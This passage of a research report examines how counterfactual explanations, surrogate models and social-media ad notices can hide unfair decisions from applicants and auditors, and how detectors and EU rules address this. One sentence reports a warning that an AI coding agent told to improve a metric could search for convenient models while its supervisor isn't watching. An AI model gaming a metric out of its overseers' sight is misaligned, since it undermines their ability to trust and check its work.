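and the explanation without gender now wins. Both criteria are standard in the field. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", meaning that the provider leaves out part of what it actually did.

### What an auditor could detect

Hinns and colleagues used the Adult-Income data to test whether an auditor could detect this kind of selection. An imaginary provider ran DiCE with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate explanations per person, and secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with full procedural access had the code, the seeds and the stated criterion, and could rerun everything. When the provider claimed to pick the closest candidate, the auditor found violations among the first ten people. When the provider claimed to pick the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations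 among the first ten people and eight among the first 100.

A small random sample can catch violations of the stated rule. If 8% of explanations break it, a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Even a larger sample can't reveal procedures the bank tried and didn't declare. Rerunning the code shows that the stated procedure can produce the letter, but the bank may have run ten others first.

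With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this, typically the seeds, and can only check whether the explanations look unusual on average. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any input and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better by that measure. DiCE's results depend heavily on chance because it stops at the first counterfactual it finds. The experiment doesn't give a detection rate for this level of access, but it shows that average quality is a poor test.

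An auditor who has only the letters can detect very little. If the bank could be using any model and any explanation method, it could have produced any explanation, and nobody can rule out that it withheld a better one. An exception is when the bank claims to use a simple model, such as a linear scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points per euro of income. If applicants pool their letters and find that the bank told women to earn more and men to earn less, the bank's description of its model must be wrong, because a linear scorecard cannot produce both kinds of advice.

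### Equally accurate models

The set F in the definition can contain more than one model because developers usually have many to choose from. Model multiplicity is when models with about the same overall accuracy behave differently. For example, two models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, with 60 of those errors in common, are equally accurate but disagree about 80 people. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes between conflicting predictions, conflicting explanations and differences in fairness. The set of near-best models is called a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses contradict each other about a samurai's death.

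*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists ordinary development choices that are enough to make equally good models give conflicting predictions: the dataset, the inputs, the type of model and its settings. An equally good model might therefore have accepted the refused applicant. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that the conflicting predictions are equally justified, which would give her a reason to contest the decision. But she would first have to learn that the other models exist, and she cannot learn that from a counterfactual about the bank's chosen model.

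The advice she gets also depends on the choice. Suppose a second model gives her 58% too, but adds only one point for each €1,000 off the loan. Reducing the loan to €14,000 then gets her only to 64%, and she would have to reduce it to €8,000 to be approved. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) looks for advice that works under every competing model, by finding the changes within her means that maximise the lowest score any of the models would give her. In the experiments, requiring more diverse models to agree could substantially reduce the chance of success, and sometimes no advice works under every model.

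Multiplicity can also help make models fairer, because developers can search the equally accurate ones for one that discriminates less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random may discriminate much more than the best available. A ban on searching would therefore rule out a way to make lending fairer without losing accuracy.

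### What disclosure reveals about the choice of model

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer searches for a model that suits it. The developer can train many plausible models and keep the one that gives the desired output, which the paper calls soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, the developer edits the numbers inside a finished model.

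For the soft version, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and kept those whose prediction error was within 1% of that of a reference model, the one a good-faith analyst would have picked from a smaller search. For 12.8% of applicants for American home-equity credit, at least one of the remaining models reversed the decision. On a German credit dataset the share was 48.5%, though the test data covered only 200 people. A different model could be picked for each person, so no single model reversed half the German decisions. The shares fell to 9.3% and 35.0% when the models also had to pass checks on calibration, ranking accuracy and, where the data allowed it, group fairness.

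Across four datasets, Chou and colleagues could use hard manipulation to reverse the decision for all but one of about 13,000 people, targeting one person at a time. A large tree model adds up values from hundreds of trees, so a developer can raise some values and lower others until the changes cancel out for everybody except one applicant. The model must have enough adjustable values to separate that applicant from the others.

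Whether an auditor would notice depends on what the developer has to disclose:

| What the auditor receives | Edited model (hard) | Model picked from many (soft) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also query access | Passes | Passes |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a model search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with query access can submit invented applications and see the scores, but the scores will be consistent whether the developer edited the model after training or selected it from thousands of trained models. An auditor with the code and data can retrain the model. This reveals editing, because the retrained model won't match the edited one. It doesn't reveal selection, because a selected model can be reproduced exactly and there is no record of the discarded ones. If the developer registers a plan beforehand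 that states which models it will try and how it will choose among them, the auditor can check that the final model came from that search.

The table is based on reasoning, not on a test with real auditors. It assumes that developers avoid outright lies because the penalties are severe, and it covers only the detection of manipulation. Query access is much more useful for finding out whether postcode affects the score. An auditor who submits the same application with two postcodes will see the score change by 12 points, whichever letter the bank sent and however it chose its model.

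Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings. None required a registered search plan, although some researchers register their studies voluntarily. In credit scoring, American rules guarantee documentation, while EU rules can also allow access to the model and its training data on request. A bank could therefore pick its model from thousands of candidates and still comply with either set of rules.

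Registration is weaker in lending than in drug trials, which Chou and colleagues cite as a precedent. A drug company registers its analysis before the results exist, but a bank already has its loan records. It could run the search in private, find the model it wants, and then register a plan that leads there. Judging the candidate models on loans that come due after registration would make this harder. Chou and colleagues recommend registration mainly for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For models that change constantly, they want companies to keep dated versions, so that a bank cannot defend an old refusal with a newer model.

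Their experiments targeted decisions, and earlier researchers called the same kind of search for convenient explanations "X-hacking". Such a search may not require a person with a motive. Chou and colleagues warn that an AI coding agent told to improve some metric could do it while its supervisor isn't watching closely. A registered plan would at least show what the people in charge had asked for.

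### Advice and reasons

The bank has a good case for sending the letter about the smaller loan. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne's view that people often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. A letter covering every input would overwhelm most readers and could expose the scoring formula or help people game it. Jabbari's experiments exclude changes to inputs that people cannot alter, purely to keep the advice realistic.

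But the dishonest provider in Hinns and colleagues' experiments used the same kind of restriction, and neither the setting nor the letter shows which motive was behind it. The harm to the applicant depends on how the model uses the missing input. Leaving out sex does her no harm if the model ignores it, but if the model penalises women, the explanation omits the fact she most needs.

A reasonable rule would let a bank choose freely which advice to give, but not present that advice as the reason for the refusal. The bank can honestly tell an applicant that she would have got €14,000, but saying "We refused you because the loan was too large" leads her to think that her address didn't matter. The bank could add a sentence naming the factors that lowered her score most, including her postcode. Barocas and colleagues warn that large sets of counterfactuals, or tools that let applicants try out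 changes, could allow outsiders to reconstruct the model. One added sentence reveals far less, so secrecy is a weak objection to it.

It is harder to prove that the bank's selection was self-serving. Records showing that staff removed postcodes from the list after seeing them in draft letters would be strong evidence. It would also be suspicious if the letters gave different advice to groups with similar finances, but somebody would have to collect them to find this out.

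Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on standard methods, and companies to disclose their method and settings until then. Hinns and colleagues favour common standards for each industry, with random seeds that the provider cannot choose freely. Standards would give companies less room to choose which explanation to show, but they could still let companies omit important reasons. If a standard required only actionable advice, every bank would leave out the postcode and still comply.

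Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's best interests. Under such a duty, a lender's self-serving choice of explanation would be wrongful even if the refusal letter was true. But the duty fits a lender awkwardly because the bank, unlike a lawyer, is the other party to the deal and profits from the interest the borrower pays.

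## Simplified models that make an unfair system look fair

A bank that won't hand over its model can offer the auditor a surrogate, such as a short list of rules, and report that the surrogate and the model agree in 90% of cases. The auditor can read the rules, run them on real applicants and count how many men and women they approve. But a surrogate can match the model that closely and still give a false picture of how fair the model is.

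In a hypothetical example, 50 men and 50 women apply. The model approves 30 of the men and 20 of the women, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The surrogate refuses five of the men whom the model approved and approves five of the women whom it refused. The two agree on the other 90 applicants, so the fidelity is 90%. But the surrogate approves 25 men and 25 women, so its approval rates are equal.

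In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a surrogate, a simplified model of its system, as proof that the system is fair. They also noted that the rules of the time required explanations without specifying what made one valid, which left a legal loophole. Their experiments produced rule lists that closely matched the predictions of unfair models but were considerably less unfair.

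### How wrong the reported gap can be

For each group g, let b_g be the share of applicants the model approves, e_g the share the surrogate approves, and d_g the share on whom the two disagree. Each disagreement changes the surrogate's number of approvals by one, up or down, so e_g can differ from b_g by at most d_g. With m for men and w for women, the error in the reported gap is therefore

|(e_m − e_w) − (b_m − b_w)| = |(e_m − b_m) − (e_w − b_w)| ≤ d_m + d_w.

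The reported gap can differ from the real one by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. In the example, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so the limit is 20 points. The error reaches this limit because the surrogate refuses all the men it disagrees with the model about and approves all such women. Errors in both directions within a group would partly cancel out.

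*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the error in the reported gap exactly equals the difference between the two groups' average scores, where each wrong approval scores +1, each wrong refusal −1 and each agreement 0. Here the averages are −10% for men and +10% for women, so the error is −20 points.

When the groups are the same size, a surrogate can hide at most twice its overall disagreement rate, so a company that reports 97.5% fidelity can be hiding a gap of at most 5 points. Overall fidelity guarantees much less when one group is small. Suppose a model approves 540 of 900 majority applicants (60%) and 20 of 100 minority applicants (20%), a gap of 40 points. A surrogate that approves 40 more minority applicants and otherwise copies the model approves 60% of both groups. It shows no gap, yet its fidelity is 96%. An auditor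 should therefore ask for the fidelity in each group as well as the overall figure.

### How much unfairness a surrogate can hide

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much fidelity a company would have to give up to make a model look fairer. They trained several kinds of complex models on four public datasets and looked for surrogates with less than half the models' unfairness. The figures below are for surrogates that use logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. The fidelity levels hold for all four fairness measures they tried, but the gaps are for the simplest one, demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction.

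| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Gap in the models' predictions | Fidelity of surrogates with less than half the unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income: earns over $50,000 | Women and men | 16–17 points | Over 92% |
| Bank Marketing: accepts a Portuguese bank's savings offer | Ages 30–60 and everyone else | 9–10 points | Over 96% |
| COMPAS: reoffends within two years | African-American and white defendants | 24–28 points | Over 81% |
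| Default Credit: Taiwanese cardholder misses payments | Women and men | 2–3 points | Over 90% |

The COMPAS results are more alarming than the Taiwanese ones. Halving the gap removes 12 to 14 points on COMPAS, but little more than a point on the Taiwanese data, where there was almost no gap to hide. Fidelity is lower on COMPAS, but this would not alert an auditor, because the fairwashed surrogates were only slightly less faithful than surrogates built with no fairness constraint.

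Testing the surrogate on people the company hasn't seen may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this and found a similar balance of fidelity and unfairness, with fidelity dropping considerably in only a fraction of cases. Waiting for the company to update its model often didn't expose the surrogate either. One surrogate on the income data had 95% fidelity to a neural network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model.

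They then proposed measuring the risk directly, by having an auditor compute the lowest unfairness that any surrogate of a certain type could have at a given level of fidelity. If that minimum is close to zero, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the model is fair. If it is close to the model's own unfairness, the company has little room for fairwashing. The range of possible unfairness was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, so fairwashing was easier there. An auditor can run this test without anyone accusing the company of anything, but needs the model's decisions.

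If a readable and much fairer formula makes over 92% of the same predictions as the old model, the company could consider using the formula for its actual decisions. It would first have to check the formula's accuracy, since a prediction can match the old model's and still be wrong.

Feature attributions have a similar weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found that models could decide by race and still keep race from ranking as the most important feature in LIME's explanations for 100% of held-out COMPAS cases, and in SHAP's for 84%.

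These experiments show what a company could do and roughly how much it could hide, but they don't show that any deployer has done this. The researchers used public datasets and trained the models themselves, sometimes making them discriminate on purpose. The lack of a known case is not very reassuring, because an auditor who sees only the surrogate could not recognise one.

### Comparing the surrogate's errors between groups

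Aïvodji and colleagues suggested in 2021 that low fidelity in particular subgroups might expose fairwashed surrogates. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea to build FRAUD-Detect, a detector that examines where a surrogate makes its errors. The table compares the fairwashed surrogate from the example with an ordinary one of the same fidelity.

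| | Ordinary surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Men whom the model approves and the surrogate refuses | 3 of 30 (10%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Men whom the model refuses and the surrogate approves | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Women whom the model approves and the surrogate refuses | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Women whom the model refuses and the surrogate approves | 3 of 30 (10%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
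| Total approvals, men and women | 29 and 21 | 25 and 25 |
| Reported gap (real gap: 20 points) | 16 points | 0 points |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

The ordinary surrogate makes each kind of error equally often for men and women. The fairwashed one wrongly refuses only men and wrongly approves only women. FRAUD-Detect calculates four rates for each group: the shares of the model's approvals that the surrogate approves and refuses, and the same two shares for the model's refusals. It compares the two lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

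KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i are the rates for one group and q_i those for the other. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and grows as they differ. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The divergence is 0 for the ordinary surrogate and infinite for the fairwashed one, because the women's list has a zero where the men's does not. Real surrogates rarely give such clear-cut results. Suppose the surrogate wrongly refuses six men and wrongly approves one, and wrongly refuses one woman and wrongly approves six. It still approves 25 of each, its fidelity is 86%, and the divergence is about 0.23.

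The auditor needs only the data and decisions of the people who complained and the ability to run the surrogate on them, not access to the model. But an auditor whose records include each person's sex can also count the model's approvals and find the 20-point gap directly. The detector therefore helps little in finding out whether the model's decisions are unequal, and more in finding out whether somebody adjusted the explanation. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that an auditor can't tell whether somebody did so by comparing the real gap with the reported one, because ordinary design choices also make the two differ.

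The researchers tested the detector on COMPAS, the income data and the Portuguese bank data, with four types of model and two types of surrogate. The divergence rose as they made the surrogates look fairer, and it could differ by more than 0.6 between an ordinary surrogate and a fairwashed one. They then simulated a company that knows about the detector and tries to keep the divergence below the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points.

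Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust on this evidence, but a company could still hide half the gap at the stricter setting. That setting would also flag surrogates that barely understate the gap. On COMPAS, the average divergence was above 0.1 for all eight combinations of model and surrogate with only 5% fairwashing. On the bank data, the averages were 0.03 to 0.05 with 5% fairwashing and 0.03 to 0.06 with 50%, so the detector could hardly separate mild from severe fairwashing. No single threshold would work for both datasets. An auditor who has the decisions could train an ordinary surrogate and use its divergence as a baseline, but that would not help where mild and severe fairwashing produce similar divergences.

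### Why some fairwashing remains

Even the ordinary surrogate in the table understates the gap, showing 16 points instead of 20. Its errors are equally common in both groups, but men are approved more often, so random-looking errors remove more approvals from men and add more for women. This brings the two approval rates closer together.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove this in general. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of the model's refusals that it approves. If both are the same in the two groups, then

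reported gap = real gap × (T − F).

In the example, T is 90% and F is 10%, so the reported gap is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points. T − F equals 1 only when the surrogate copies every decision, so any other surrogate with evenly spread errors makes an unfair model look fairer, even if nobody intended it. The detector's threshold must therefore allow for some accidental fairwashing, which means a company can make a small deliberate adjustment without being detected.

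The formula also shows why an auditor must require high fidelity as well as low divergence. A surrogate with T at 70% and F at 30% in both groups would have a divergence of 0 but show a gap of only 8 points.

Hinns and colleagues summarise the research as showing that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general. That is true of any method that guarantees only high fidelity, but the proof does not mean that every imperfect surrogate understates the gap. A surrogate that wrongly approved one extra man and one extra woman would approve 31 men and 21 women, and the reported gap would still be 20 points. Errors can also exaggerate the gap, but Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues set that case aside because a company would have no reason to use such a surrogate.

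Ordinary surrogates can also have errors that fall unevenly across groups. Balagopalan and colleagues trained surrogates for models of income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, with no attempt to mislead anyone. For surrogates that imitate a whole model, fidelity differed between protected groups by up to 7.4 points. Balancing the groups in the training data did not reliably remove the gap. A detector that looks for uneven errors can therefore raise false alarms.

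However, the same experiments suggest that honest mistakes have a limited effect on the reported gap. That effect depends on how much the average errors differ between groups, which was at most 4.9 points for these surrogates. Halving the COMPAS gap would remove much more, 12 to 14 points. These figures come from different datasets, so they can't be used to set a threshold, but a large discrepancy deserves more suspicion than a small one.

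Proof of intent would have to come from elsewhere. If the company's training code limits the surrogate's gap to less than the model's gap, somebody chose to make the surrogate fairer than the model. A company that trained many ordinary surrogates and kept the fairest would have no such limit in its code, and neither would one that searched for a convenient model.

### Checking attributions and samples

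FRAUD-Detect doesn't work for a list of feature weights, because the list produces no decisions for an auditor to compare. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested three ways to check whether LIME and SHAP explanations identify the right input. They used models that decided by race or sex, and the same datasets as Slack and colleagues.

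Two of the checks alter inputs and measure how much the model's output changes. If an explanation is true, the output should change a lot when PGI alters the inputs listed as important, and very little when PGU alters those listed as unimportant. In ten comparisons between true and misleading explanations, PGI failed three times and PGU seven times. Both use artificial cases, as LIME and SHAP do, so the same manipulation can distort their results.

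The third check, AXE, uses only real cases. To predict the model's decision about a person, it finds the people with the most similar values for the input that the explanation ranks first, and uses the model's decisions about them. If a model decides by race and the explanation ranks race first, this prediction should nearly always be right. In the experiment, it was right at least 95% of the time for explanations that ranked the protected attribute first, and 68% to 77% of the time for those that ranked the decoy first. AXE identified the true explanation in all ten comparisons.

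The test was easy because each model used a single input and the researchers built the competing explanations by hand. The result would be less clear for a lending model that combines dozens of inputs. AXE also measures only how well an input predicts the decisions, so where postcode and ethnicity are closely linked, an explanation that names the wrong one could score almost as well as the correct explanation.

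Companies can also mislead auditors without any explanation method, by giving them a selected sample of records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measured how much a dataset has to change before the less favoured group's rate of positive decisions reaches 80% of the other group's. On three of seven datasets, some methods reached that threshold with a divergence from the original data that rounded to 0.00. An auditor would need a very large sample to notice such a small change.

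Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. They argue that fair reasoning depends on what the model would do if only the protected attribute were different, and that past decisions cannot show this without assumptions about causes. This argument is convincing when an auditor has only records and explanations. An auditor who can query the model is better off, but the company may control which system answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, therefore propose audits that check the answers against an independent source.

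### How misleading explanations affect trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations persuade people who know the subject. They recruited 47 American law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should or should not use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

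The researchers then built a bail model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also made three surrogates with almost the same fidelity. In the main test, each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
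|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' written reasons confirm that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Warning them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent this effect. The 41 participants were divided among four versions, so each percentage is based on only about ten answers. The difference between 70% and 88% may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either figure and roughly 10% is too large to dismiss. The participants were students answering an online survey, so the result may not apply to judges or professional auditors.

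These surrogates misled people in a different way from the one in the lending example. With 98.2% fidelity and two groups of equal size, the gap between the groups in the third surrogate's decisions could differ from the gap in the model's by at most 3.6 percentage points. Anyone who had run the surrogate on real defendants and counted the results by race would have found nearly the same gap. But the students only read the rules, which gave an innocent reason for the same decisions.

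A surrogate can make an unfair model look fair even when it matches the model on every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two inputs that always have the same value, one of which the model should not use. The model uses the forbidden input and the surrogate uses the permitted one, so their outputs are always the same. The surrogate shows the correct gap in outcomes but makes the permitted input look like the cause.

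The remaining six students could explore different explanations of the bail model. For example, they could ask how it treated defendants of different races and get back rules sorted by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference makes sense because these students could ask about race even when the first explanation left it out.

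## "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X

Researchers built both the unfair models and the misleading explanations in the experiments on surrogate models, but companies also give explanations to real users, and online advertising is the best-measured case. Facebook introduced a notice headed "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014, and YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) later added similar ones. Outsiders can check these notices more easily than a bank's refusal letters, because any researcher can buy an ad and compare the criteria they chose with the notice.

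Three processes determine who sees an ad. The platform infers each user's traits from their profile, clicks and browsing. An advertiser then picks an audience by those traits, for example women aged 25 to 40 in Berlin who are interested in yoga. Finally, the platform runs an auction among advertisers, and its algorithm chooses which people in that audience see which ad. A notice can therefore list every choice the advertiser made without explaining why the ad reached one woman in that audience and not another.

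### How Facebook chose which reason to show

For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and others wrote a browser extension that recorded Facebook ads and their notices. Thirty-five of their colleagues and relatives installed it, and it collected 26,173 ads. A typical notice began with one reason, such as that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. It then added that there might be other reasons, and gave an age range, a gender and a location.

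The researchers couldn't tell what these notices left out, because they didn't know how Acer and the other advertisers had targeted their ads. So they bought their own ads, which recommended a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at the people who had installed the extension. To make sure the ads were shown, they bid €25 per thousand views, about three times the price Facebook suggested. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant, and the researchers collected 254 notices from 14 people.

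In 79 campaigns, the researchers required everyone who saw the ad to have two or three specific traits, but no notice showed more than one of them. When the traits were of the same type, all 52 notices, from 23 campaigns, showed the most common one. For example, an ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. When the types differed, demographic traits took precedence over interests, interests over contact details that the advertiser had uploaded, and contact details over behaviour, such as purchases. The order in which the researchers entered the traits made no difference.

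This rule tends to hide sensitive targeting because it favours the criterion that explains least. Suppose a platform has 2 billion users, and an advertiser wants people who are interested in both video games (1 billion users) and help for gambling addiction (1 million). The first criterion only halves the possible audience, whereas the second reduces it to one user in 2,000. Information theory measures the difference. A criterion that a share p of users meet carries

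log₂(1/p)

bits of information, which is 1 bit for video games and about 11 for gambling addiction. The notice would show the 1-bit reason. Illnesses, debts and addictions affect fewer people than popular hobbies interest, so the rule usually omits them. It doesn't always do so. Andreou and colleagues note that a political leaning may be both more sensitive and more common than playing tennis, and the rule would then show the sensitive trait. But the order of types makes matters worse, since earlier research found that people often consider targeting by behaviour more sensitive than targeting by demographics.

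An advertiser could exploit the rule by adding a harmless criterion of the same type that nearly everyone meets. The ad would keep almost all of its audience, but the notice would show the harmless criterion instead of the sensitive one. Facebook would then mislead users on the advertiser's behalf without intending to. Facebook users therefore depend on the honesty of both the platform and the advertiser, whereas the refused loan applicant depended only on the bank's.

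The notices also left out exclusions. In three campaigns, the researchers excluded people with a certain trait, and no notice mentioned it. This matters because ProPublica, an American news organisation, had shown in 2016 that advertisers could exclude users by race from seeing housing ads, which is illegal. People who saw such an ad would not have learned of the exclusion from the notice, and those excluded would have seen neither the ad nor the notice.

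Facebook's notices sometimes included a criterion that nobody had chosen. Andreou and colleagues set no location in 65 campaigns, but every notice suggested that the advertiser may want to reach people who lived in or near the place where the participant was. The word "may" kept the statement from being strictly false, so they classify it as misleading rather than incorrect.

The notices were especially vague about data from outside Facebook. About 45% of the ready-made targeting traits for American users came from data brokers, companies that compile records on people's finances, purchases and homes. When the researchers used a trait supplied by the broker Acxiom, the notice named Acxiom but not the trait, so a user could not tell whether the advertiser had selected her for her net worth or the kind of shops she liked.

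Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often any of this happened to Facebook users in general. But one campaign with known criteria is enough to prove that a notice was incomplete, and the researchers had dozens of such campaigns. They inferred the exact rule from the pattern of results, so it is less certain, and they present it only as likely.

### What EU law now requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, made these voluntary notices mandatory. Under Article 26, a platform must give each user "meaningful information" about the "main parameters" that determined who would see an ad. According to an explanatory recital, the platform should also tell the user the main criteria used for profiling and how to change them. This duty is separate from the right to an explanation in data protection law.

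Article 39 is meant for auditors. It requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to keep a public library of all their ads, and to keep each ad in it for at least a year after it stops running. The library must list the main parameters used to select or exclude groups of people, and platforms must make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate and complete. According to another recital, the library should cover both the advertiser's targeting and the platform's delivery.

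Article 26 also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that this ban applies even where data protection law would allow the platform to process the data. A complete notice could therefore reveal that an ad is illegal, but a platform could conceal this by listing only one harmless criterion. Article 26 requires notices to give only the "main" criteria, which leaves the platform to decide which ones to include.

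### What 48,511 notices contained

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined how platforms carry out both duties. The researchers used 48,511 notices from volunteers in Germany who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records ads. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and went back to 2017. To compare platforms, the researchers used 3,500 notices each from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, all from September 2024 to March 2025.

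They derived four tests from the DSA. Granularity is whether a notice gives actual values, such as "aged 18–24", or only a category, such as "your age". Attribution is whether the user can tell if the advertiser or the platform chose the criterion. Data source is whether the notice shows where the information came from, such as the user's profile, her activity on the platform, tracking on other websites or a list from the advertiser. Accuracy is whether the notice includes the criteria that mattered and no others.

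| | Facebook | Instagram | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with specific values | 98.6% | 99.6% | 76.8% | About 1% |
| Who chose the criteria | Separate headings for the advertiser's choices and Meta's inferences | 56% advertiser, 33% Meta | 88.6% advertiser, none the platform's algorithm | 84% unstated, 11% Google |
| Texts that give a data source | 84%, among the half that the researchers could classify | 72% | About 15% | About 15% |

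YouTube did worst. The researchers classified 98.9% of its texts as generic, such as "Your activity" or "Websites that you've visited". Instagram did best overall, but Meta's notices were still vague when an advertiser had uploaded a customer list. They didn't show whether the user had been matched to the list by email address, phone number or name, a detail that was already missing in 2018.

For the first three tests, software searched the notices for typical phrases, so the figures describe the wording and not whether it was true. A notice could also score high for granularity without explaining much. "Aged 18 or over and living in Germany" counts as precise because it gives values, although it describes most people in the country. About 89% of Facebook's texts in the sample concerned demographics, time or location.

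In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) applied a stricter standard to 3,868 Facebook ads shown to 201 Americans. They counted a notice as generic if it gave only the United States as the location, along with age, gender or language, and found that 67% of the notices for local ads were generic. Someone might see an ad for an event in her town and learn only that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

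A generic notice can still correctly record what the advertiser chose. Meta's Advantage+ audience tool now lets advertisers leave the choice of audience to an AI system that learns from past purchases, browsing and responses to ads. If the advertiser sets only age and country, a notice that lists the advertiser's criteria can show only those, and the user learns nothing about the system that selected her. Castleman and Korolova think this is the likely reason for the generic notices, but they could not see which ads had used the tool.

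The researchers also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Seventy-four participants told Facebook to show them fewer ads about either parenting or weight control. Compared with a control group, they had no statistically significant drop in such ads, but the groups were small enough that the test could have missed a moderate effect. The average share of parenting ads fell from 16% to 14% among people who used the setting and rose from 13% to 19% among those who didn't, which might mean the setting worked a little.

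### One ad with different explanations on YouTube

To test accuracy, Benzaamia and colleagues looked for YouTube ads that different users saw for the same reason. They created four new profiles. One was not logged in, one was logged in with personalised ads off, one had personalised ads on but search history off, and one had both on. Each profile ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car" and "Online Banking".

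Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles, with the same advertiser, campaign and web address. The profile with both settings on received notices that listed search terms as a reason, while the other three received notices that gave only the time of day and general location. The researchers conclude that YouTube used the search terms in every case but disclosed them selectively.

That is the most plausible reading, since the ads appeared after matching searches, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Unlike the Facebook researchers in 2018, Benzaamia and colleagues didn't buy the ads themselves, so they didn't know the actual targeting criteria. An advertiser can target people in several ways within one campaign, and some profiles might have qualified by location alone. Eleven ads are also a small sample. If the researchers are right, the people who received the least complete notices included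 those who had turned off personalisation, perhaps because they cared most about how Google used their data.

### How Facebook's notices changed with the law

Benzaamia and colleagues used the older Facebook notices to track the wording from September 2017 to March 2025. They divided the record into three periods, named after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the DSA.

| Period | What the notices contained | What was unclear |
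|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, "pre-GDPR" | Plain criteria such as age, place and interests, nearly always attributed to the advertiser | How advertisers had compiled their customer lists |
| 2019–2022, "post-GDPR" | More kinds of criteria, including employer, education, app use and videos watched | Whether the advertiser or Facebook had made the choice, and often where the data came from |
| 2023–2025, "post-DSA" | The advertiser's choices and the user's activity under separate headings | The details behind broad topics, such as having "interacted with ads about travel" |

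The last redesign made it clearer who had chosen the criteria but gave less detail about the criteria themselves, though the DSA raises questions about both. Some items disappeared, such as whether a user's friends had liked the advertiser's page.

The dates suggest that the law influenced the notices, but they don't show how much. The GDPR took effect in 2018, in the middle of the period the researchers call "pre-GDPR", and Meta announced its later redesign in February 2023, a year before the DSA applied in full. Some of the lost detail may also reflect criteria that advertisers could no longer choose. Castleman and Korolova report that Facebook removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, partly because of American settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads, while it moved advertisers towards AI targeting.

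### What the public ad libraries leave out

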